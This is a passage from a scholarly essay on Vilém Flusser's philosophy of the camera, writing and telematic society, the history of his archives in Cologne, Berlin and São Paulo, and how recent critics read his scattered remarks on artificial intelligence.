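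In *Appareil et caméras chez Vilém Flusser, objections et critique*, the French philosopher Huyghe thinks the problem starts with Flusser's definition of "apparatus". Either the camera is an apparatus and Flusser has defined the term wrongly, or the definition is right and the camera is not an apparatus.

Huyghe's main reason is that a camera has many settings, and he considers adjusting them real work that starts afresh with every picture. An industrial machine has few, because its owner wants to know in advance what it will produce. Huyghe notes that Flusser's film-maker functions thanks to the apparatus, for it and in it, but never works *with* it. He also argues that an exposure lets in a short stretch of time that nobody planned. In the picture of the cyclist, for example, the photographer chose 1/15 of a second but not the shape of the streak that the movement left on the film. Huyghe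 admits that most people just press the button. He blames the industry for simplifying and automating photography, and thinks that Flusser mistook these changes for the nature of the camera.

The experimental photographer shows that Huyghe's account of Flusser is a little too simple. Huyghe relies heavily on *Post-History*, a gloomier book from the same years, in which Flusser leaves people hardly anything to do but withdraw. In the photography book, Flusser says outright that some photographers escape being functionaries. But this exception creates a problem for the definition, because "program" now has to mean two things. If the program is everything the camera can do, then it already included Müller-Pohle's blind pictures, since they came out of an ordinary camera, and he was playing with it, not against it. If the program is only the normal way of using a camera, then he did break it,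 but cameras also allow a great deal that is not in their program, which is more or less what Huyghe says.

Flusser's most promising answer relies on probability. He equates information with improbability, so on his account the functionary keeps producing likely pictures while the experimenter looks for unlikely ones. This is coherent and fits *Transformance* well, but it means that the functionary and the free photographer differ only in degree. The English edition contains another possible answer, a remark that photographers can build their own cameras. A photographer who builds one has got behind the program, but only by writing a new one, so the description of a user facing a program written by others no longer applies. In a 1991 text, Flusser went further and praised images made without a camera. Lenot rightly notes that such images show what cameras cannot do but do not force a camera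 to do anything.

Huyghe has the stronger argument about the camera as an object, partly because he is writing in French. The ordinary French word for a camera is *appareil photo*, so denying that it is an *appareil* sounds absurd. English speakers would give up the word more easily. But Huyghe also sees that Flusser's "apparatus" usually means something much larger than the object, a whole institution in which the photographer works, and the camera's adjustable settings don't refute that. However thoughtfully the woman with the cyclist uses her camera, a picture editor will still decide whether anyone sees the result. Flusser doesn't explain what freedom is for, whereas Huyghe gives the photographer something to do even when there is nothing to resist. Morris-Reich, in *Retreat from Nihilism*, calls Flusser's idea of freedom narrow and essentially negative, because it exists only as a response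 to a much stronger order.

### The telematic society

*Ins Universum der technischen Bilder* ("Into the Universe of Technical Images", 1985) takes up the political question that the photography book left open. Flusser wrote in it that the book would not exist, or would be very different, without Müller-Pohle. He describes culture as a series of steps away from concrete experience. People first made solid objects, then flat images, then lines of text. Finally they broke the lines into points, such as numbers, bits and grains of silver on film. Points have no extension, so nobody can see or grasp them until an apparatus puts them together. A technical image is therefore a mosaic that looks like a surface only from a distance, and people make one by pressing keys until the points form something meaningful.

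Flusser thought the effect of these images depended on how they were distributed. In the television society he knew, a few centres sent out images and millions of people received them, each alone and unable to answer. He thought that this would end in a totalitarian society of functionaries, even if no one intended it. But the cables could also carry images both ways. If every receiver could also send, alter an image and pass it on, people and machines would make new information together, in what he called the telematic society. Its members would have little use for the idea of an author who creates from nothing, since Flusser held that new information always comes from recombining old information, and that people do this better in conversation than alone. His model was chamber music, in which the players improvise together and need no conductor.

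He thought either outcome was possible and saw that most people preferred to be entertained. But his argument has a gap. In the earlier *Post-History*, he had described how apparatuses use the chatter of people in networks to learn about the masses and program them better. A network in which everyone sends would supply far more of this material than television ever did. Two-way cables are therefore not enough to distinguish the telematic society from its opposite. The difference also depends on who can read the traffic and what they do with it, and Flusser says much less about this.

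### *Die Schrift* and *Vampyroteuthis infernalis*

Sander records that Flusser, Müller-Pohle and Volker Rapsch decided in 1986 to start a publishing venture together. Their imprint, Immatrix, published two of Flusser's books in 1987.

*Die Schrift* ("Writing") is subtitled *Hat Schreiben Zukunft?* ("Does Writing Have a Future?"), and Flusser answers that it has very little. He holds that the alphabet trained people to think in lines, with causes before effects and premises before conclusions, and that historical awareness and criticism grew out of this habit. He argues that other codes now store and transmit most information better. Numbers had never belonged in alphabetic text, because they stand for quantities and not spoken sounds, and they were leaving it for the computer. He goes through the uses of writing, including poems, letters, newspapers and instructions, and asks what could replace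 each. Instructions are the clearest case, because a rule written for a person becomes a program written for a machine, and nobody then has to read and obey it. Flusser feared that criticism might disappear along with the linear writing that had made it possible, and that literate people would have to start again as if in kindergarten.

An obvious objection is that people with computers type all day. Flusser could answer that he was asking which code matters most, and typed messages do travel as numbers. But this answer hardly addresses his main worry. If critical thinking depends on the habit of reading and writing lines, how the machine stores them matters little.

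Flusser wrote *Vampyroteuthis infernalis* with Bec, who contributed drawings and a mock scientific report. The title, Latin for "vampire squid from hell", is the scientific name of a small deep-sea animal. Flusser had visited the aquarium in Monaco in February 1981. The book begins with real zoology and gradually turns into fable. It contrasts humans, who stand upright, reach for things and work on them, with the squid, which floats in darkness, lights up its surroundings with its own body and draws the world in with its arms. Humans store what they know in objects such as stone and paper, which resist them and outlast them. Flusser's squid doesn't need objects, because it signals with its skin and clouds of ink, impressing its information directly on other squid by seduction and deceit.

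Flusser uses the squid's point of view to examine people. He suggests that a society that turns from making objects to sending images is becoming more like the squid, and he finds this both attractive and horrible. The book is unreliable as biology, since the real animal has no ink sac and lives mostly on debris that drifts down from above. These errors do little harm to the fable, but they mean that the animal cannot serve as evidence for anything. Flusser and Müller-Pohle rejected a preface that Moles had written for the book, and his friendship with Flusser ended in May 1988.

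### Prague, November 1991

German universities were by then more welcoming than French ones had been, and in 1991 Flusser taught as a visiting professor in Bochum. That November he travelled to Prague, where he lectured at the Goethe Institute on the 25th. He had been back to the city at least once before, for three days in May 1986, under Communist rule, with his son Victor and the Becs. Two days after the lecture he died in a car accident near Bor, in western Bohemia, on the road from Prague to the German border. Some accounts wrongly say that he was on his way to give the lecture.

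## The archives and Flusser's statements on artificial intelligence

Flusser left some 2,500 typescripts, most in German or Portuguese. In 1992 his widow Edith set up an archive for them in The Hague and Munich, helped by their son Miguel Gustavo, Vera Schwamborn and Klaus Sander, who later compiled the chronicle of Flusser's life. Researchers need these papers to establish when Flusser had an idea or how often he used a phrase, because his published books are a poor guide to both.

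### Cologne, Berlin and São Paulo

Flusser gave his essays short titles that reveal little about their subjects. The founders therefore read the texts and assigned keywords by hand, settling on 197 keywords in about five months. Miguel Gustavo Flusser wrote a database program that let users combine up to eight keywords. Jóri and Schindler report in *(Re-)Archiving Flusser* that Schwamborn later said the "Flusser Hypertext" had strongly influenced the scheme. This was an unfinished 1990 experiment that Bernd Wingert programmed at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe. A hypertext lets readers follow linked passages in different orders. By 2017 the keyword system was available only as a printed index in the archive's folders.

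Edith had not finished indexing the letters when the family prepared to move to Barbados. She thought it unwise to take the papers along, and in 1998 she entrusted them to Siegfried Zielinski, then director of the Academy of Media Arts in Cologne. The original typescripts went to the city's Historical Archive. When Zielinski's chair moved to the Berlin University of the Arts (UdK) in 2007, photocopies went with it and the originals stayed in Cologne.

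On 3 March 2009 the main building of the Cologne archive collapsed because of construction work on an underground railway line. It buried most of the city's records, and by one estimate about a third of them were heavily damaged. Flusser's typescripts happened to be in a room that staff could empty completely, and they were unharmed. Photocopies in Berlin would have preserved the text if the typescripts had been destroyed.

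Berlin also has originals that the other two collections lack, including one of Flusser's last typewriters and the 1,368 items of what Edith named his "Traveling Library". Since Flusser hardly ever cited anyone, these books are valuable evidence of what he read. They include Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, Heidegger's *Sein und Zeit* and a 1965 manual of chess openings. The library is incomplete, however. It contains nothing by Walter Benjamin, whom Jóri and Schindler think Flusser must have read, so the absence of a book is only weak evidence that he had not read it.

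The third collection grew out of a 2012 agreement between the UdK and the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo. A team under the media scholar Norval Baitello spent two years digitising the Berlin copies, printed them out and opened them to the public in October 2016. In *The Archive and Its Double*, Mademli, Moe and Schamboeck (2021) compare the three collections to a hall of mirrors and doubt that searching for originals is worthwhile. They are right when the aim is to read an argument, but paper and ink may help to date an undated typescript, and a black-and-white photocopy loses most of that evidence.

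The Cologne archive is making better copies. In April 2017 it agreed with Miguel Gustavo Flusser, who holds the copyright, to scan the originals in colour and put them online free of charge. By December at least one typescript was on its website. But the scans are images, so searching all the texts for a phrase remains difficult. In May 2026 Lenot still could not get access to a database covering everything Flusser wrote.

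The media sociologist Maren Hartmann became academic director of the Vilém Flusser Archive in Berlin in February 2016. After Jóri's contract ended in May 2024, the archive announced Mirjana Mitrović as its new research assistant, with plans for her to work on the history of the "nomadic archive". In a 2025 appeal, *Voices on the Vilém Flusser Archive*, the staff asked past visitors for short testimonies to help make the collection more visible at the university and beyond.

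### When Flusser wrote what

Rodrigo Maltez Novaes, who helped reorganise the Berlin folders and now edits Flusser's books, told Jóri and Schindler that almost all the publication dates differ from the dates of writing. He would like to rearrange everything by the decade in which it was written. Publishers often rejected or delayed Flusser's manuscripts, and Flusser altered texts for later editions, so even careful readers get the chronology wrong.

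Two articles in the May 2026 special issue of *Flusser Studies* on Flusser and artificial intelligence misdate his statements. Giraud's *Fantômes dans la machine (l'hypothèse de l'anabase)* dates a warning about computers and lasers to 1991, although its own footnote dates the typescript to 1976. Park's *Humanization of Objects and Objectification of Humans* cites the 1983 photography book for the sentence that all apparatuses are "artificial intelligences", but Flusser added that sentence in 1989.

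Flusser wrote *Communicology: Mutations in Human Relations?* in the late 1970s, but the English edition, edited by Novaes, came out only in December 2022, according to flusser.club. Kerinska's *The Destiny of the Technical Image* quotes a French version in which Flusser already argues that coloured surfaces, from shop windows and television to T-shirts and bottle labels, have replaced black-and-white print as the main thing that programs people. This earlier work suggests that he had a general theory of codes and then tried it out on the camera, although readers who began with his photography book could easily suppose that he had started from the camera and generalised.

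*Vom Subjekt zum Projekt: Menschwerdung*, which Flusser was working on at the end of his life, again changed the view of his work when it was published after his death. In it he describes people as knots in a net of relations, with nothing at the centre, and proposes a "negative anthropology" that would be chiefly a practice. Lenot and Gottlieb, who edited the special issue, take him to mean in their *Introduction* that being human is strictly impossible and that people must attempt it anyway. He also used the image of the net in a 1988 lecture in Bern, where he said that artificial intelligences could occupy the knots just as well as people, or that the knots could stay empty.

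### What he called an artificial intelligence

The special issue opens with Lenot's *La caméra photographique est une intelligence artificielle*, a compilation of Flusser's uses of the term "artificial intelligence". Lenot searched a database of all the French texts and whatever he could find online in other languages. He counts 28 original mentions in French, 19 in *Ins Universum der technischen Bilder* and 23 in *Die Schrift*, for which he used the English translation. The earliest comes from an April 1982 lecture in Marseille on the school of the future, and the last from the Prague lecture two days before Flusser's death. Flusser uses the plural about two thirds of the time, so he usually means devices rather than a field of research.

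The French count should be nearly complete, but the rest is a sample with gaps. For example, it lacks a sentence from the unpublished essay "Backlash" about levers equipped with simulations of the nervous system, which Raley and Samolsky (2023), in *Does AI Have a Future?*, quote at the head of their chapter. Lenot warns that a larger search might change the results. On the evidence he has, he finds that Flusser used "artificial intelligence" in several senses, all "obviously unrelated" to its meaning today, and that his use of the term developed little between 1982 and 1991.

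Flusser gives his broadest definition of artificial intelligence in *Ins Universum der technischen Bilder*, where he distinguishes information that someone produces intentionally from information produced automatically. By this definition, chimpanzees at typewriters are artificial intelligences, though extremely primitive ones. If one of them happens to type "banana", a reader gets a word that nobody intended to write. A photographer intends to take a picture, but optics and chemistry place each grain of silver on the film. Flusser accordingly said in a lecture at Aix-en-Provence in November 1985 that "the photographic camera is an artificial intelligence". He argued that industry had first automated the shaping of materials, and that the camera began to automate the shaping of information.

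He gave a different reason in the 1989 addition to the photography book, where he wrote that all apparatuses calculate and are in this sense artificial intelligences. The two reasons do not cover the same things, since a chimpanzee at a typewriter does not calculate. He used the term even more broadly in *Die Schrift*, where he called a printed book "a piece of artificial intelligence" because it stores information in small units, the letters, outside anyone's head.

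Flusser's forecasts in *Die Schrift* are more specific. He thought artificial intelligences were far faster than people but stupider, and still too stupid to decode letters, "perhaps only for the time being". He expected them to learn to speak, write poems nonstop, and take over the ordering of ideas and much of reading. Computers now do all of this, so Lenot is right to call some of his visions premonitory. The warning about the word still holds, because a definition that includes Victorian cameras was bound to include today's language models too. Flusser also did not explain how a machine could learn from examples, though he did expect machines to become more competent by conversing with people.

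### Defeat, merger and the power to refuse

Flusser makes his gravest statement about artificial intelligence in the Aix lecture. He describes the amateur's snapshot as an example of an artificial intelligence that nobody controls, and says that "uncontrolled automation is the defeat of man as a subject". He adds that a fully automated culture would function like nature. Someone who finds a hammer can ask what its maker wanted it for, but that question makes no sense for a pebble. If programs designed the goods and the pictures, and then the next programs, people could adapt to their own products, as they do to pebbles, but could not ask what they were for.

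Flusser rewrote the lecture in English for the journal *Leonardo*, where it appeared in 1986. The English text uses "artificial intelligence" only twice, compared with eleven times in the French, and omits the sentence about the camera. His October 1984 article on the camera's shutter release also differs between languages. In French he wrote that robots would replace people in work and artificial intelligences would replace them in knowledge. In the Portuguese version he gave people the role of supplying the meaning of it all. In an English typescript he sounds almost relieved that "we need no longer bother to change the world".

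He took his social model for this relief from Plato and repeated it from 1982 to 1986. Robots would be the slaves, artificial intelligences the craftsmen, and all humans philosopher-kings. School would become the purpose of the state. But in *Ins Universum der technischen Bilder* he also argued that this utopia is impossible, because robots "cannot do our suffering for us" and without suffering there is neither consciousness nor happiness. Raley and Samolsky rightly give this passage as much weight as his promise of relief.

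The same book contains his best-developed thoughts on living with such machines. A network that made people more competent would do the same for artificial intelligences, and people would then face an unpleasant choice between humanising the machines and turning themselves into apparatuses. Flusser immediately wonders whether this view is outdated. In the telematic society, he says, people and machines will be so closely coupled that separating their contributions will make no sense. He sees the photographer with her camera as an early form of this union. He says people will become freer "the more competent" their computers are. He imagines an artificial intelligence behind his terminal that turns fractal equations into pictures, showing him something he could never have drawn by hand.

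Yet he also insists that only human intelligences can say "no" to all this. He thinks they can do so because they are able to step back from it, not because they built it.

If people and machines merge completely, it is hard to see who will be left to refuse. Flusser's wording partly avoids this problem, since he mostly says that the difference between the two will disappear from the information they produce. Two people can write a text together and forget who wrote which sentence, yet either can still refuse to publish it. But he goes on to say that the two intelligences will fuse into a single unit, and then neither can refuse what the other does.

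In a 1984 lecture in Avignon, Flusser said that the person of the future will think, decide and act like an artificial intelligence, and will differ only in being committed to giving it all a meaning. This person will do so in dialogue with all other people and all artificial intelligences. But if artificial intelligences take part in that dialogue, they seem to share the one task that was supposed to set people apart.

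Flusser describes the camera in conflicting ways. In *Ins Universum* it is part of a union that frees people, while in the Aix lecture it could eliminate them. Both date from the same year, so a change of mind over the decade cannot explain the conflict. The difference is who is in control. At Aix, Flusser praises photographs that the photographer wanted but that are mistakes by the standards built into the camera. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that better computers make people freer. A more advanced camera might have detected the cyclist in the dusk and automatically frozen her motion, and a photographer who liked the streak would have had to override the camera to get it.

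### Later readers

In *Flusser on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Tratnik says that Flusser did not address the topic explicitly, a claim that Lenot's counts refute. Her comparison with Alan Turing is more useful. In 1950 Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's, whereas Flusser, in Tratnik's reading, asks what the machine's program allows and what it leaves the user to do. She also borrows his distinction between "true" creativity, which introduces something radically new, and "variational" creativity, which recombines what already exists. Apparatuses are capable only of the second, and she extends this verdict to language models.

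The extension is doubtful. The number of possible thousand-character texts is finite, and they include every sonnet and short proof that anyone will ever write. Saying that a result was already among a machine's possibilities therefore rules out very little. And if all new information recombines old information, as Flusser believed, then human creativity is also only recombination.

Tratnik does allow that language models might produce new information, since Flusser once wrote that new information comes about by mistake, and language models make mistakes, known as hallucinations. By the standard of the Aix lecture, however, somebody has to want the mistake. The artist Lionel Bayol-Thémines meets that condition. He runs image models on his own computers and repeats carefully worded prompts until the models produce something aberrant.

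Raley and Samolsky see a tension in where Flusser places artificial intelligence historically. He assigns it to the age of the alphabet, since it will write faster than people and, as he says, "make better history than we do", but also to the age of technical images, which is supposed to end history. They suggest that this partly reflects his wavering over whether the machines are creative or merely fast. They place their own hope in the reader he imagines at the end of *Die Schrift*, who accepts the machine's menus but can still apply his own criteria. They find that Flusser left the ethics of a dialogue between people and machines largely unexplored. The Avignon lecture supports this finding, since he announces such a dialogue there without explaining how it would work.

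Kerinska asks how generated pictures fit Flusser's definition of a technical image. She distinguishes photographs and conventional computer graphics from a third class, images that artificial intelligence makes by statistically recombining huge collections of earlier ones. A photograph of a cyclist requires a cyclist, and a computer graphic requires someone to model the bicycle, whereas an image generator requires neither but depends on a great many existing pictures. This adds to Flusser's account, which derived technical images from scientific texts and paid much less attention to their dependence on other images. Cocho-Bermejo and Cadaval Pereira (2026), in *Symbiotic Cognition Beyond Flusser's Telematic Society*, also think his scheme needs another stage, in which people, machines and materials share in sensing and responding.

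Park, one of Flusser's more sympathetic readers, finds two movements in his work. Objects come to resemble people, first their limbs and then their thinking, and people come to resemble the objects. "We imitate our simulacra," Flusser wrote. Park sees this confirmed in users who break their thoughts into prompts and then wait, select and correct. But Park also makes the most damaging criticism, arguing that Flusser never settled what an apparatus is. An apparatus is supposed to produce information, yet Flusser also includes "intelligent tools" that do physical work, and Park asks how a self-driving car should then be classified.

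He also accuses Flusser of "excessive theoretical ambition" for trying to reduce everything people think and do to elements of programs. He finds it plausible that photographers come to move in short, separate steps, but not that photographs make everyone who looks at them do the same. He doubts even more that film has this effect, since viewers see it as a continuous flow. The objection also applies to Flusser's claims about refusal, because if programs accounted for every human thought, they would account for saying "no" as well.

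Giraud starts from that refusal. He doubts that playing against the apparatus is still enough, because apparatuses now feed one another and the art world has turned the experimental photographer's pictures into merchandise. Flusser had made a similar argument in 1984, when he wrote that behaviour opposed to the programs serves them as feedback. Giraud therefore turns to *Post-History*, in which Flusser suggests retreat, modelled on monasteries. A true photographer, on this view, is someone who can decide not to press the button. Giraud cites Henri Cartier-Bresson and Sergio Larrain, who both eventually stopped taking photographs.

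His diagnosis is stronger than his remedy. He concedes that monasteries pioneered the strict timekeeping that factories later adopted, and that spiritual retreats are also popular in Silicon Valley. He also considers who owns the systems, a question that Lenot and Gottlieb say Flusser "studiously avoids". If a few companies own the programs, a photographer who puts down her camera keeps her dignity, as Flusser wanted, but does not change who owns them.
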